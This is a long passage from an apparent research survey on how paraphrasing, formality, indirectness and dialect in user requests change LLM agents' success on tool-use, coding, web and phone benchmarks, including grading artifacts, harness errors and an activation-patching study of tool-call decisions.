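Chen and colleagues use this test for 400 questions about an email archive, which a model answers from retrieved emails. With indirect requests, the number of correct answers fell from 371 to 358 (p = 0.007). These figures are consistent with 17 answers becoming wrong and 4 becoming right. If 100 had become wrong and 87 right, the net change would still be 13, but p would be about 0.4. So a paired test can detect a small average drop if nearly all the changes go in one direction. Like the robustness ratio, though, it misses effects that cancel, since large and equal values of b and c give no evidence of a shift.

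Running each task several times per condition gives it a success rate instead of a single outcome. Chen and colleagues run each agent task three times per wording style, average the runs, and subtract the average for the original wording. They then bootstrap over tasks to get a 95% confidence interval for the average difference. A program randomly draws tasks from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculates their average difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program resamples whole tasks because three runs of the same task are not independent evidence.

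The bootstrap is unreliable when only a few tasks change from pass to fail or from fail to pass. If rewording 400 questions loses five correct answers and gains none, nearly every resample contains at least one of those five, so the bootstrap gives a p-value of about 0.013. McNemar's exact test gives 0.0625, the chance that five fair coin tosses all land the same way. Chen and colleagues chose the exact test for their single-run data for this reason.

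In their results, the 0.05 threshold also separates two nearly identical effects. Emotionally charged requests and Colloquial Singapore English each lowered success by 8.7 percentage points in ToolTalk, the set of tool-using conversations. The 95% interval was −18.7 to +0.7 (p = 0.080) for emotionally charged requests and −18.0 to −0.7 (p = 0.028) for Colloquial Singapore English, so only the second effect counts as significant. They make 42 such comparisons for their main model and do not correct for the number of comparisons, so about two would fall below 0.05 by chance if wording never mattered. The effects of indirect and formal requests in ToolTalk have p-values below 0.001 and are unlikely to be due to chance, but the results just below 0.05 need replication.

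Neither test can rule out an effect that the rewriter had on all the rewordings, because the interval only covers how results might differ on other tasks reworded by the same process.

### Different tool calls, same result

Some researchers compare what agents do instead of whether they succeed. They need a baseline for how much agents vary when the request stays the same, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides one. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, did each of 19 office-type tasks ten times, with the same wording each time. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, and the temperature was 1.0, a common default.

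Yagubyan compares two runs by listing the names of the tools in the order the agent called them. The similarity of the lists is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. If one run searches the contacts, checks the calendar and sends an email, and another skips the calendar, the similarity is 0.67. The average similarity over all tasks and models was 0.87. The arguments given to the tools, such as search terms and dates, matched less well, with an average overlap of 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final replies were identical.

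A study that counted every changed argument or reply as an effect of wording would therefore find many such effects even if it never changed the wording. Most of these changes also seem harmless. The overlap of arguments had no significant relation to success, whereas tasks where an agent's tool sequences were highly similar across runs had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. The link between tool sequence and success is partly built into the scoring, because a run had to call every required tool to count as correct. There is more direct evidence that changes in arguments can be harmless, since an agent can search for "Alice" or "alice" and find the same person.

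Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with rewordings. On the WorkBench office tasks, casual requests seemed the most damaging style when measured by tool calls, lowering the agreement between the agent's calls and the reference calls by 14.75 points. But task success fell by only 0.4 percentage points, well within what chance could produce.

### How much of the effect comes from rigid grading

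Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that strict rules for recognising a correct answer caused much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and graded the answers with the usual automatic rules and also with a language model as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

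The largest difference appeared on multiple-choice questions. The customary method for these calculates which option the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, rather than reading a written answer, and the result can change with the labels and layout of the options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, had a standard deviation across the templates of 0.28 with this method and 0.005 with the judge. The model could evidently answer most of the questions even when the customary method scored it low. The ranking of four open models was also more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

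A grader that matches text can avoid this problem if it accepts all the forms a correct answer might take. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the automatic grader simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, so 1/2 and 0.5 both count. Its results were as stable across templates as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artifact of evaluation, but their own check by human annotators shows that wording often affected individual answers. The annotators graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. The models ran without random sampling, so run-to-run variation can explain little of this. The average hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled.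 These results support the claim that benchmark averages are stable under fair grading, but two users who phrase the same question differently may still get different answers.

These models all answered once, and the argument applies to agents only where the grading is similar. The clearest example is GAIA, a benchmark of questions that involve web browsing and file handling. Its grader requires an exact match with a short reference answer after some normalisation. Suppose the reference answer for the population of Paris is the full census figure. An agent asked casually "whats the population of paris" might reply "about 2.1 million", which the grader would reject even if the agent had found the right page. Rabanser and colleagues saw larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench for several models. They suggest that on open-ended tasks, a small misreading can lead to a different search strategy.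 That is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in their grading, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Regrading the same GAIA answers with a judge would show whether exact matching contributed to the drops.

GAIA had another fault that could be mistaken for a wording effect. The Princeton team found that agents could sometimes reach the reference answers, either in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team has closed these routes for its final results. If an evaluation leaves such copies accessible, an agent that searches the web for the exact text of a question is more likely to find one if the question keeps its original wording. Rewording the question would then lower the agent's score by making it less likely to find the answer online.

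A model judge also makes errors. Chen and colleagues examined 44 answers to email questions that went from being marked right to being marked wrong after a change of style, even though the model had the right email. In nine of them, about a fifth, the apparent wording error was a grading error caused by the reference answer or an overly strict judge. This share is approximate because Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes and one author reviewed them.

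End-state checks avoid most of this, but a check that also looks for text can still be strict about wording. Some τ-bench tasks require particular amounts in the agent's messages, so an agent that adopts a casual customer's tone and writes "about $54" instead of 54.04 would fail.

Other grading faults affect every wording equally. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, for example, mentions that the team had to manually correct errors in the automatic grading of CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. If a faulty check makes a task impossible to pass, the agent fails it however the request is worded. This leaves the robustness ratio unchanged but shrinks the measured drop in percentage points. If half of the tasks are impossible, a fall from 80% to 60% on the others appears as a fall from 40% to 30% overall. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues found no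 consistent change in robustness when they removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, although success rates rose.

### When the harness misreads the request

Even when a wording effect is real and the grading is correct, the effect may not come from the model that acts as the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* gives an example in which the agent, Qwen3-235B without step-by-step reasoning, manages a 15-step purchasing project. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step again. An episode counts as a success only if the agent carries out each due step exactly once and does nothing else.

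In two of the four setups, the agent has to work out what to do from either the conversation alone or the conversation and an accurate checklist. In the other two, the harness keeps track of the project. Each time the user writes, the harness runs the matcher, a separate call to the same model that decides which step the message refers to. The harness then adds an instruction for the agent, such as one saying that the step is already done. In the strictest setup, it also blocks any action that its records rule out.

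The researchers had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, reword the requests, and compared 64 episodes in each condition.

| Setup | Success, original wording | Success, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
| Conversation and checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instructions from the harness | 92% | 58% |
| Instructions and blocking | 100% | 78% |

Rewording made no significant difference in the two text setups, but it lowered success by 34 and 22 percentage points in the two that used the matcher. After rewording, the matcher was still right on about 97.6% of the 1,216 requests, down from 100%. This small error rate was enough to lower success that much because one missed step fails the whole episode. Each episode has 19 such requests, so if errors were independent, only about 63% of episodes would have none.

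Nearly all the errors involved one paraphrase, "the major equipment acquisition" for "place the main equipment order". The matcher matched it to a neighbouring step that also concerned equipment. The harness then reported that the step was already done or not yet possible, and the agent followed this message and skipped the step. When the same model read the phrase as part of the conversation, it identified the right step. Switching to an agent model that follows instructions more closely would not help, and might make the problem worse. The researchers recommend that the harness show which step it has identified, and ask the user when it cannot identify one.

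The agent as a whole was sensitive to wording, and it makes no difference to the customer which component misinterpreted the request. But a researcher who saw only the success rates could easily attribute the failures to the model. Finding the cause required the stored record of the matcher's decision on each turn.

The experiment is also an example of a shared wording effect. The McNemar tests for the two matcher setups gave p-values below 0.001, so the drops were not due to chance. But the same few rewritten phrases recur across the 64 episodes, and one of them caused almost all of the drop. A different phrase for that step might have caused hardly any drop.

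## How far success rates move on general agent benchmarks

Rewording a request has lowered agents' success rates by between 0 and about 16 percentage points, depending on the agent, the benchmark and what else the researchers changed besides the wording.

### The Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted the 165 GAIA questions and the 26 verified airline tasks of τ-bench. The protocol specifies five runs of every original request and five rewordings of it, which GPT-4o wrote in the naturalistic style. The agent can browse the web, run code and handle files on GAIA, and can use a list of airline tools on τ-bench.

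In the latest table, Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, agents' prompt robustness ratios range from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82. Princeton also publishes each agent's average ratio across GAIA and τ-bench. Combined with the GAIA ratios, these averages imply τ-bench ratios from about 0.78 to 1.00, with a median of about 0.91.

In earlier tables, which covered fewer agents, the ratio ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 (Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*) and from 0.74 to 1.00 (Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). The old and new GAIA figures are not directly comparable because the Princeton team closed the routes to leaked answers and fixed a missing import that had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file.

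Multiplying the success rate on the original wording by the ratio gives the approximate success rate on the rewordings. The table shows these estimates for three models on both benchmarks and for the agent with the largest fall on GAIA. I matched agents to GAIA rows by their accuracies.

| Agent | Benchmark | Original wording | Ratio | Reworded | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
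| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.91 | 57% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 1.00 | 79.5% or more | None |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.73 | 24% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.87 | 53% | 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.66 | 9% | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 1.00 | 20.5% or more | None |
| Agent with the largest fall | GAIA | 68.5% | 0.77 | 53% | 16 |

A lower ratio does not always mean a larger fall in percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest ratio on GAIA, but it answered so few of the original questions that its success rate could not fall by many points. The agent in the last row has a higher ratio but lost almost four times as many points.

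The median fall in success rate after rewording is about 9 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on τ-bench. The relative drops are further apart, at about 18% and 9% going by the median ratios, because agents complete more of the τ-bench tasks in the first place. Ten of the 15 agents have a lower ratio on GAIA than on τ-bench, and five have a higher one.

Chance explains little of the effect on GAIA. The agent that lost 16 points has an outcome consistency of 0.84. With five runs per task, and assuming its runs on the reworded tasks are equally noisy, the difference between its success rates on the original and reworded tasks has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Twelve of the 15 agents lost more than 4 points. But faulty rewordings and strict grading may account for part of these losses, and more runs would not fix either problem.

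τ-bench has few tasks, so any single agent's ratio is uncertain, but the average across all 15 agents is more informative. That average is about 0.90, whereas agents with no sensitivity to wording would average roughly 0.97, since the cap lowers the average slightly. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the agents' results are not fully independent because they all received the same rewordings.

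Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail on purpose, with a probability of 0.2, through errors such as failed authentication. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their original success rate despite these faults, but only two did when the questions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but a failed tool call usually returns an error message, whereas an agent that misreads a question can get ordinary search results and not notice its mistake.

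### Why rewording might do more damage on GAIA

One explanation is that τ-bench is more structured than GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be why agents' overall reliability has improved more on τ-bench, and add that difficulty and the evaluation protocol may also contribute. The same reasoning could apply to wording, because an airline agent can do only a limited number of things. To change a booking, it has to call a particular tool with a valid reservation number and date. If it misunderstands the customer, the tool may reject the call, or the customer may correct the agent before it changes anything.

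A GAIA agent has far more freedom. It writes its own search queries, and a slightly different query can bring up different pages. Those pages influence the next query, so the agent may drift further from the answer with each step, with no customer to tell it that it has misunderstood.

Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between robustness and level on GAIA, whose three levels range from simple lookups to tasks that require an agent to coordinate several tools. This counts against the explanation that misreadings grow during a search, because rewording should then do more damage on questions that need more steps. The result isn't decisive, because even a simple lookup can start with an open search, and most of the damage might come from the first query.

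The benchmarks also differ in many other ways, including their harnesses and grading, so comparing them can't settle the matter. On τ-bench, the simulated customer's wording may already vary between runs of the original request. If so, the baseline includes some of the variation the test is meant to measure, which would make the measured effect smaller.

A better test would change how much freedom the agent has while keeping the tasks, rewordings and grading the same. For example, researchers could save a collection of web pages that contains the answers to a set of GAIA questions. One group of agents would search it with free text, and another would choose from a short list of topics and documents. If the explanation is right, rewording should lower success rates less in the second group. Researchers could also give agents more freedom on τ-bench by letting them write their own database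 queries instead of calling the airline's tools.

A second test could find out how misreading a reworded question makes the agent fail. Researchers would take failed runs on reworded questions, replace only the first search query with one from a successful run on the original wording, and let the agent continue. They would need to do the same with failed runs on the original wording, because a good query might help those succeed too. If the replacement helped many more of the reworded runs succeed, it would suggest that the misreading causes failures by leading the agent to search for the wrong thing.

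### ReliabilityBench

Gupta measured a similar fall on simpler tasks in ReliabilityBench, which simulates four services (scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping). The experiments used five tasks from each service. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, with two agent designs. One alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and the other also reflects on its failures. Gupta ran each configuration twice.

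Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% at the medium level of perturbation, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

These falls can't be attributed to paraphrase alone, because the medium level also replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats, reorders constraints, adds irrelevant information and has the user correct something partway through the task. The light level includes only the first three of these changes, and Gupta reports that the steepest part of the drop occurred there. This suggests that the irrelevant information and corrections were not the main cause, but no condition tests any one change separately.

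The sample is also very small. Gemini's percentages fit 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, which would be eight runs of each task at each level. Gupta must have pooled runs with and without deliberately added tool faults to reach 160. Two faulty rewordings could account for nearly all of the 14 lost successes, if the agents always failed those two tasks after rewording.

Gupta's examples of failures don't settle the cause either. AI travel agents left out payment information when confirming a booking, and support agents sometimes closed tickets they should have passed to a more senior team. An agent could make either mistake even if it fully understood the request.

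### Coding agents

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) separated the style of a request to a coding agent from the information in the request. It started with two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Both give an agent a written description of a bug to fix or a feature to add in an existing software project, then check its code with automated tests.

These descriptions are more formal than what developers type. Kim, Gwon and colleagues found that 87% of 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents were casual, whereas 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal. They had GPT-5.4 sort the sentences of each description by type of information, such as the observed failure or the steps for reproducing it, and then rewrite the description in the style of real requests. They told it to preserve code, error messages and file paths. Another model, tested beforehand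 against samples labelled by human annotators, checked the results. This left 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

Comparing the original descriptions with complete rewritten ones isolates the effect of style fairly well. Four models attempted every task three times in each condition.

| Model | Bug fixes, original | Bug fixes, rewritten | Features, original | Features, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
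| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.4% | 57.8% | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | 56.4% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54.9% | 55.7% | 43.2% | 42.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 42.2% | 38.3% |

The average change was 0.0 percentage points for bug fixes and −1.8 for feature requests. None of the eight differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rewriting also removed headings and grouped sentences by type, so style, order and layout together had little effect on the average.

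This does not rule out a small effect. For feature requests, the 95% interval for the average effect of including the user's motivation runs from 0.2 to 8.2 points. If the style comparisons are about as imprecise, they could easily miss an effect of 2 or 3 points. Gains on some tasks and losses on others could also cancel out in the averages.

The effect may have been so small partly because the rewriting preserved technical details. A coding agent can search the project for an error message or a function name, and these were the same in both versions. A casual description that replaced a function's name with a vague phrase might lower the success rate more, but it would also remove information.

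Removing information had a much larger effect. Kim, Gwon and colleagues took bug reports that described only the problem and the desired behaviour, and deleted the desired behaviour. Success fell by 7.1 to 8.9 percentage points, a significant drop for all four models. They also built a version of the benchmark that matches the information in real requests, most of which state only the problem. Seven models lost an average of 6.4 points on it, a relative drop of about 14%.

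These results suggest that the much larger gaps in *Saving SWE-Bench* were probably due more to missing information than to casual style. Kim, Gwon and colleagues didn't test the strongest coding models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and their agents could not ask the user for the missing details.

### Computer and phone agents

Studies of agents that operate a screen often change how much the instruction explains, so the effect of wording alone is hard to isolate. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, to state what the grading program would check, while trying not to make the tasks trivial. Over three runs per task, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%, and Kimi 2.5's from 50.8%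 to 55.5%.

The clarified instructions state success criteria that the originals omit or leave unclear, so the gains do not measure sensitivity to paraphrase. But they do show that ambiguous instructions can distort such a measurement on OSWorld. If an original instruction has two reasonable interpretations, a paraphrase may happen to favour one, and the success rate will change because the task has changed. Researchers would need to fix the ambiguous instructions before rewording them.

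Tests of wording would also need many runs of each version, because an agent's results can vary between attempts at the same task. In ten attempts at each task, an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 169 phone tasks, each with two versions of the instructions. The concise version states the goal and any necessary constraints, and the detailed version describes, step by step, one way to complete the task. The models completed 35.2% of attempts with the concise instructions (655 of 1,859) and 34.4% with the detailed ones (639 of 1,859).

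These totals are similar, but some models showed larger differences between the two kinds of instructions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 51.5% of tasks with detailed instructions and 41.4% with concise ones. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, did better with concise instructions, completing 23.7% of tasks compared with 16.6% with detailed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 63.9% with both. Each model attempted each task only once with each kind of instructions, so chance may account for some of these differences.

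The instructions also affected how the agents worked. Among successful attempts, 46% of those with concise instructions included at least one step off the workable routes, compared with 37% of those with detailed instructions. Success rates alone don't show this difference. But because the detailed instructions tell the agent how to do the job, the comparison tests guidance more than wording.

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 249 real requests for a phone agent, collected in interviews with 28 adults aged 59 to 84 in China. The requests are much shorter and less explicit than those in ordinary phone benchmarks, and agents did substantially worse on them. Some depend on what is on the screen, such as "Screenshot this page", and others leave out necessary details. Rewriting such a request in a standard form can add information, so even comparing the original with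 the rewrite may not isolate the effect of wording.

### Web agents and function calling

Clean measurements are hardest to find for agents that act on websites. GAIA covers web research, which differs from filling in a form or completing a purchase. Kim and colleagues, who ran the household experiments, also reviewed earlier work on agents. They cite one study that varied instructions freely without distinguishing types of paraphrase, and another that paraphrased actions and objects systematically but tested only robot models. The other robustness studies they list did not vary the user's request, so they don't show how a web agent would respond if a customer phrased an order differently.

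Function calling means choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, and many benchmarks test it one call at a time. Ideally, a test of how wording affects these calls would also run them, since two different arguments may have the same effect. The purchasing experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* comes close to this. When the agent had only the conversation to work from, rewording made no significant difference. The experiment used three rewrites of each of 108 templates, but every rewrite kept the noun that identified the step, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the user calls the same thing by a different name.

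## Indirect, formal and dialect requests

An agent may fail a reworded task because it doesn't treat the message as an instruction, or because it acts on only part of the message. The most detailed evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' email-assistant study, in which indirect and formal requests led agents to leave work undone.

### Direct and indirect requests

A direct request has a grammatical form that matches its purpose, as in "Translate the song", which uses the imperative, the usual form for an order. An indirect request has some other form, as in "I need this song translated", and the listener has to work out that it is a request. Both examples come from *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026), which classifies messages to ChatGPT using speech act theory, the study of what people do by saying things.

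Researchers define indirect requests differently. Šekrst and Karlić count "Can you translate this song?" as indirect because it literally asks about an ability. *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2024) treats "Could you please increase the temperature?" as the plain version of the indirect "It's cold in here". Chen and colleagues count both hints and conventional openings such as "I was wondering what..." as indirect.

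People often make requests indirectly. Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 English messages from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had made public, and found that the indirect share of requests rose from 34.3% to 41.7%. Fragments such as "translate song" and pasted text with no instruction accounted for the whole rise. Statements like "I need this song translated" and questions like "Can you translate this song?" made up about a quarter of requests in both years, and are closer to what Chen and colleagues tested. Public conversations may not be typical of private ones, and people may write differently to an agent than to a chatbot.

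### Losses from indirect and formal wording

Chen and colleagues ran their main agent tests with gpt-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model. ToolTalk has 50 conversations with 194 user messages and 28 tools, and a conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. WorkBench has 90 email tasks, and the agent can see 26 tools on every task, though it needs only the email tools. The researchers averaged three runs per task and compared the results with those for the original wording of the same task.

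With the original wording, the agent succeeded in 52.7% of ToolTalk conversations and 90.7% of WorkBench tasks. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Wording | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (control) | −2.0 (−9.3 to +4.0) | −2.6 (−8.1 to +2.6) |
| Indirect | −22.4 (−35.4 to −10.9) | −10.7 (−17.8 to −4.1) |
| Formal | −13.9 (−22.9 to −5.6) | −12.2 (−21.1 to −4.1) |
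| Casual | −4.0 (−12.7 to +4.0) | −0.4 (−5.6 to +4.8) |
| Emotionally charged | −8.7 (−18.7 to +0.7) | −8.5 (−15.6 to −1.9) |
| Ungrammatical | −9.3 (−18.7 to −0.0) | −4.1 (−9.6 to +1.5) |

Polite, indirect wording caused a relative drop in performance of 43% on ToolTalk and 12% on WorkBench. Casual wording (lowercase letters, slang and loose punctuation) had no significant effect on either benchmark. The direct control also had no significant effect, which suggests that having a model rewrite the requests does little harm in itself.

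Formal wording seems to hurt performance only when the model has to act. When the same model answered questions about an email archive, formal wording lowered its accuracy by only 1.0 point (p = 0.39). Treating a polite message as a question is usually correct when the task is to answer questions, but it can make the model fail when the task is to delete an email.

### Dialects

The dialect results come from synthetic text at maximum feature density, so real speakers' messages might cause smaller losses.

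| Variety | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Indian English | −14.7 (−25.3 to −4.7) | −1.9 (−7.0 to +3.3) |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −8.7 (−18.0 to −0.7) | −7.0 (−14.1 to −0.0) |
| Nigerian English | −6.8 (−14.3 to +0.7) | −0.4 (−5.2 to +4.1) |
| Black South African English | 0.0 (−7.3 to +7.3) | −0.7 (−6.3 to +4.8) |

Only Colloquial Singapore English caused a significant loss on both benchmarks, and its WorkBench interval barely excludes zero. Indian English caused the largest loss on ToolTalk but hardly any on WorkBench. The effect of dialect also depended on the model. Black South African English did not change gpt-5.6-terra's average on ToolTalk, but it lowered the smaller gpt-5.4-mini's score by 18.0 points.

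Chen and colleagues suggest that dialect does more harm than isolated grammatical slips. On the email questions, the four dialects lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 1.8 for ungrammatical requests. In the agent tests, however, the dialects did less harm than ungrammatical requests. They lowered scores by an average of about 7.5 points on ToolTalk and 2.5 on WorkBench, compared with 9.3 and 4.1 for ungrammatical requests. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, so neither ranking is secure.

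Other dialect research mostly concerns models that answer once. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) summarises several such studies. One paired over 1,200 reasoning questions in Standard English with African American English versions, and models did poorly on the latter. Another included natural conversations in Indian English, and models predicted words in these less accurately than in American conversations. This makes it less likely that the synthetic text alone caused the Indian English loss on ToolTalk, although predicting a word is very different from using tools.

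The amount of training text in each variety of English may affect performance. *Trans-EnV* (2025) suggests this as the reason scores on question benchmarks were lower for Newfoundland, Welsh and Irish English than for Australian English. But the amount of training text doesn't readily explain why the same synthetic Indian English hurt performance on one agent benchmark and had little effect on the other.

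### Actions left undone

On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 percentage points with indirect wording and 10.3 with formal wording (p < 0.001 for both). But the rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly with either indirect wording (up 3.0 points, p = 0.14) or formal wording (down 1.9 points, p = 0.35). The two other models that Chen and colleagues ran on ToolTalk showed the same pattern.

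The success rate fell more than the share of required calls the agent made, because one missing call fails a whole conversation. ToolTalk corrects the history before every turn, so the agent's earlier mistakes didn't cause these omissions. In real use, the omissions could also disrupt later steps.

On WorkBench, the share of runs in which the agent made no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2% with formal wording (p < 0.001). With indirect wording it rose only to 1.5%, which is not a significant change. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages and the 270 runs in each condition. The last row contains the remaining runs, assuming no run belongs in two rows.

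| Outcome on WorkBench | Original | Indirect | Formal | Emotionally charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 245 | 216 | 212 | 222 |
| Unwanted change to the databases | 24 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| No tool call | 1 | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Some tool calls, task unfinished, no unwanted change | 0 | 33 | 12 | 26 |

Formal wording led to 33 fewer completed runs and 32 more runs without a tool call, so most of the loss probably came from runs in which the agent never started. With indirect wording, the agent nearly always started but often stopped before making the required change. For example, it may have found the right email and only described it, or it may have asked the user a question, which the end-state check would count as a failure. Emotionally charged requests produced a similar pattern to indirect ones.

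The original wording produced the most unwanted changes. An evaluation that counted only harmful actions would therefore rate the agent as slightly safer with indirect and formal requests, even though it completed less of the work. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting omitted work and unsupported actions separately. They don't give these measures for the dialects, so it is unclear whether omitted work explains the losses there.

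### Where the main verb goes

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the grammar of the requests. They used a dependency parser, a program that identifies which words in a sentence depend on which others, to find the main verb of each original request. They then checked whether it was still the main verb after rewording.

In the instruction "Delete Sam's last email", the main verb is "delete". Rewording it as "I wanted to ask whether you could delete Sam's last email" makes "wanted" the main verb and moves "delete" into a subordinate clause. Rewording it as "I have no use for Sam's last email" drops "delete" altogether. Chen and colleagues found that indirect rewordings dropped the original verb in 16% to 40% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Formal rewordings kept it in 68% to 91% of cases but often moved it into a subordinate clause.

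| Wording | ToolTalk: original verb still the main verb | WorkBench: original verb still the main verb |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (control) | 64.6% | 31.1% |
| Indirect | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Formal | 27.4% | 15.5% |
| Casual | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Emotionally charged | 55.8% | 22.2% |
| Ungrammatical | 48.3% | 25.6% |

On ToolTalk, the two styles that most often displaced the verb also caused the largest losses. Verb displacement explains the WorkBench results less well. Casual requests kept the verb in place almost as rarely as formal ones but lowered scores by only 0.4 points, compared with 12.2 for formal requests. Verbose requests kept it even less often than formal ones, at 14.4%, and had no significant effect. The parser matches particular verbs, so it counts the verb as lost when "get rid of" replaces "delete", even though the order is just as clear. Whether a sentence still sounds like an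 order probably matters more than the position of one verb.

The instructions for writing the formal requests support this interpretation, because their sample phrases include "I wanted to check..." and "I am trying to confirm...". The published instructions are for rewriting questions about an email, where such openings are harmless. If the rewriting model followed them on WorkBench, an order to delete an email could have become a question about whether someone could delete it. The judge that checked meaning might have missed this, because its published prompt is to check whether both versions request the same information, not whether both tell the agent to act.

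Indirectness may therefore explain part of the effect of formal wording. The 33 runs without a tool call equal 11 of the 90 tasks failing in all three attempts, so someone could read the requests involved in an hour and check whether they still sound like instructions. A cleaner test of formality would use only orders with polite framing, such as "Please delete Sam's last email at your earliest convenience."

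### A verb that switches tool calls on or off

Researchers cannot easily trace how the models in the email study decide whether to act, because the models are too large or too closed. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, examined this decision inside Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave it a file-writing tool and a programming task, and changed only the verb at the start of the request. One pair of requests began "Save the function body in solve.py" and "Explore the function body in solve.py". With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the first token of its output shows whether it is starting a tool call or writing ordinary text.

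The researchers kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision, so the perfect contrast within these pairs results from selection. They also compared several kinds of message on 300 tasks.

| Message | Share opening with a tool call |
|---|---|
| Greeting, empty message or unrelated question | 0% |
| Task description with no verb in front | 32.3% |
| Neutral verb, such as "handle" or "process" | 86.7% |
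| Analysis verb, such as "discuss" or "explore" | 0% |
| Execution verb, such as "write" or "save" | 100% |

Gong and colleagues used activation patching to find where the decision to call a tool forms. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the text. The researchers ran the model on the "write" version of a request, copied the activation at the last position before the output, and inserted it into a run on the "discuss" version. When they did this at layer 24 of 36, the model opened a tool call on all 200 test prompts, although the text still contained "discuss".

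They then reduced the difference to a single vector. If h_i(write) and h_i(discuss) are the layer-24 activations for pair i, the vector is the average over 300 training pairs:

μ = mean of [h_i(write) − h_i(discuss)]

Adding μ to the activations of the "discuss" prompts raised the tool-call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the activations of the "write" prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. In a separate control, adding a random vector of the same length produced tool calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, and subtracting one stopped only 2.3% of calls on execution prompts. The effect therefore depends on the direction of μ, not just its length.

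The results with neutral verbs suggest that Qwen3-8B tends to call the tool unless something discourages it. This tendency comes mostly from the part of the system prompt that shows how to format a call, since the model almost never called the tool when Gong and colleagues removed that part. Analysis verbs activate internal features that weaken this tendency. Disabling the five strongest of these, out of 655,360 features in four layers, raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while disabling random features had no such effect. One feature in the group most responsible for suppressing calls is linked to words such as "none" and "nothing".

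Changing "write" to "discuss" changes what the user wants, so a different response is not yet an example of sensitivity to wording. Someone who asks to discuss a function has not asked for a new file, so Qwen3-8B is right to answer in text. Whether the model calls a tool also depends on which tools it has. With only a file-writing tool, "review" led to a tool call 4% of the time, but with a tool for submitting reviews, it always did.

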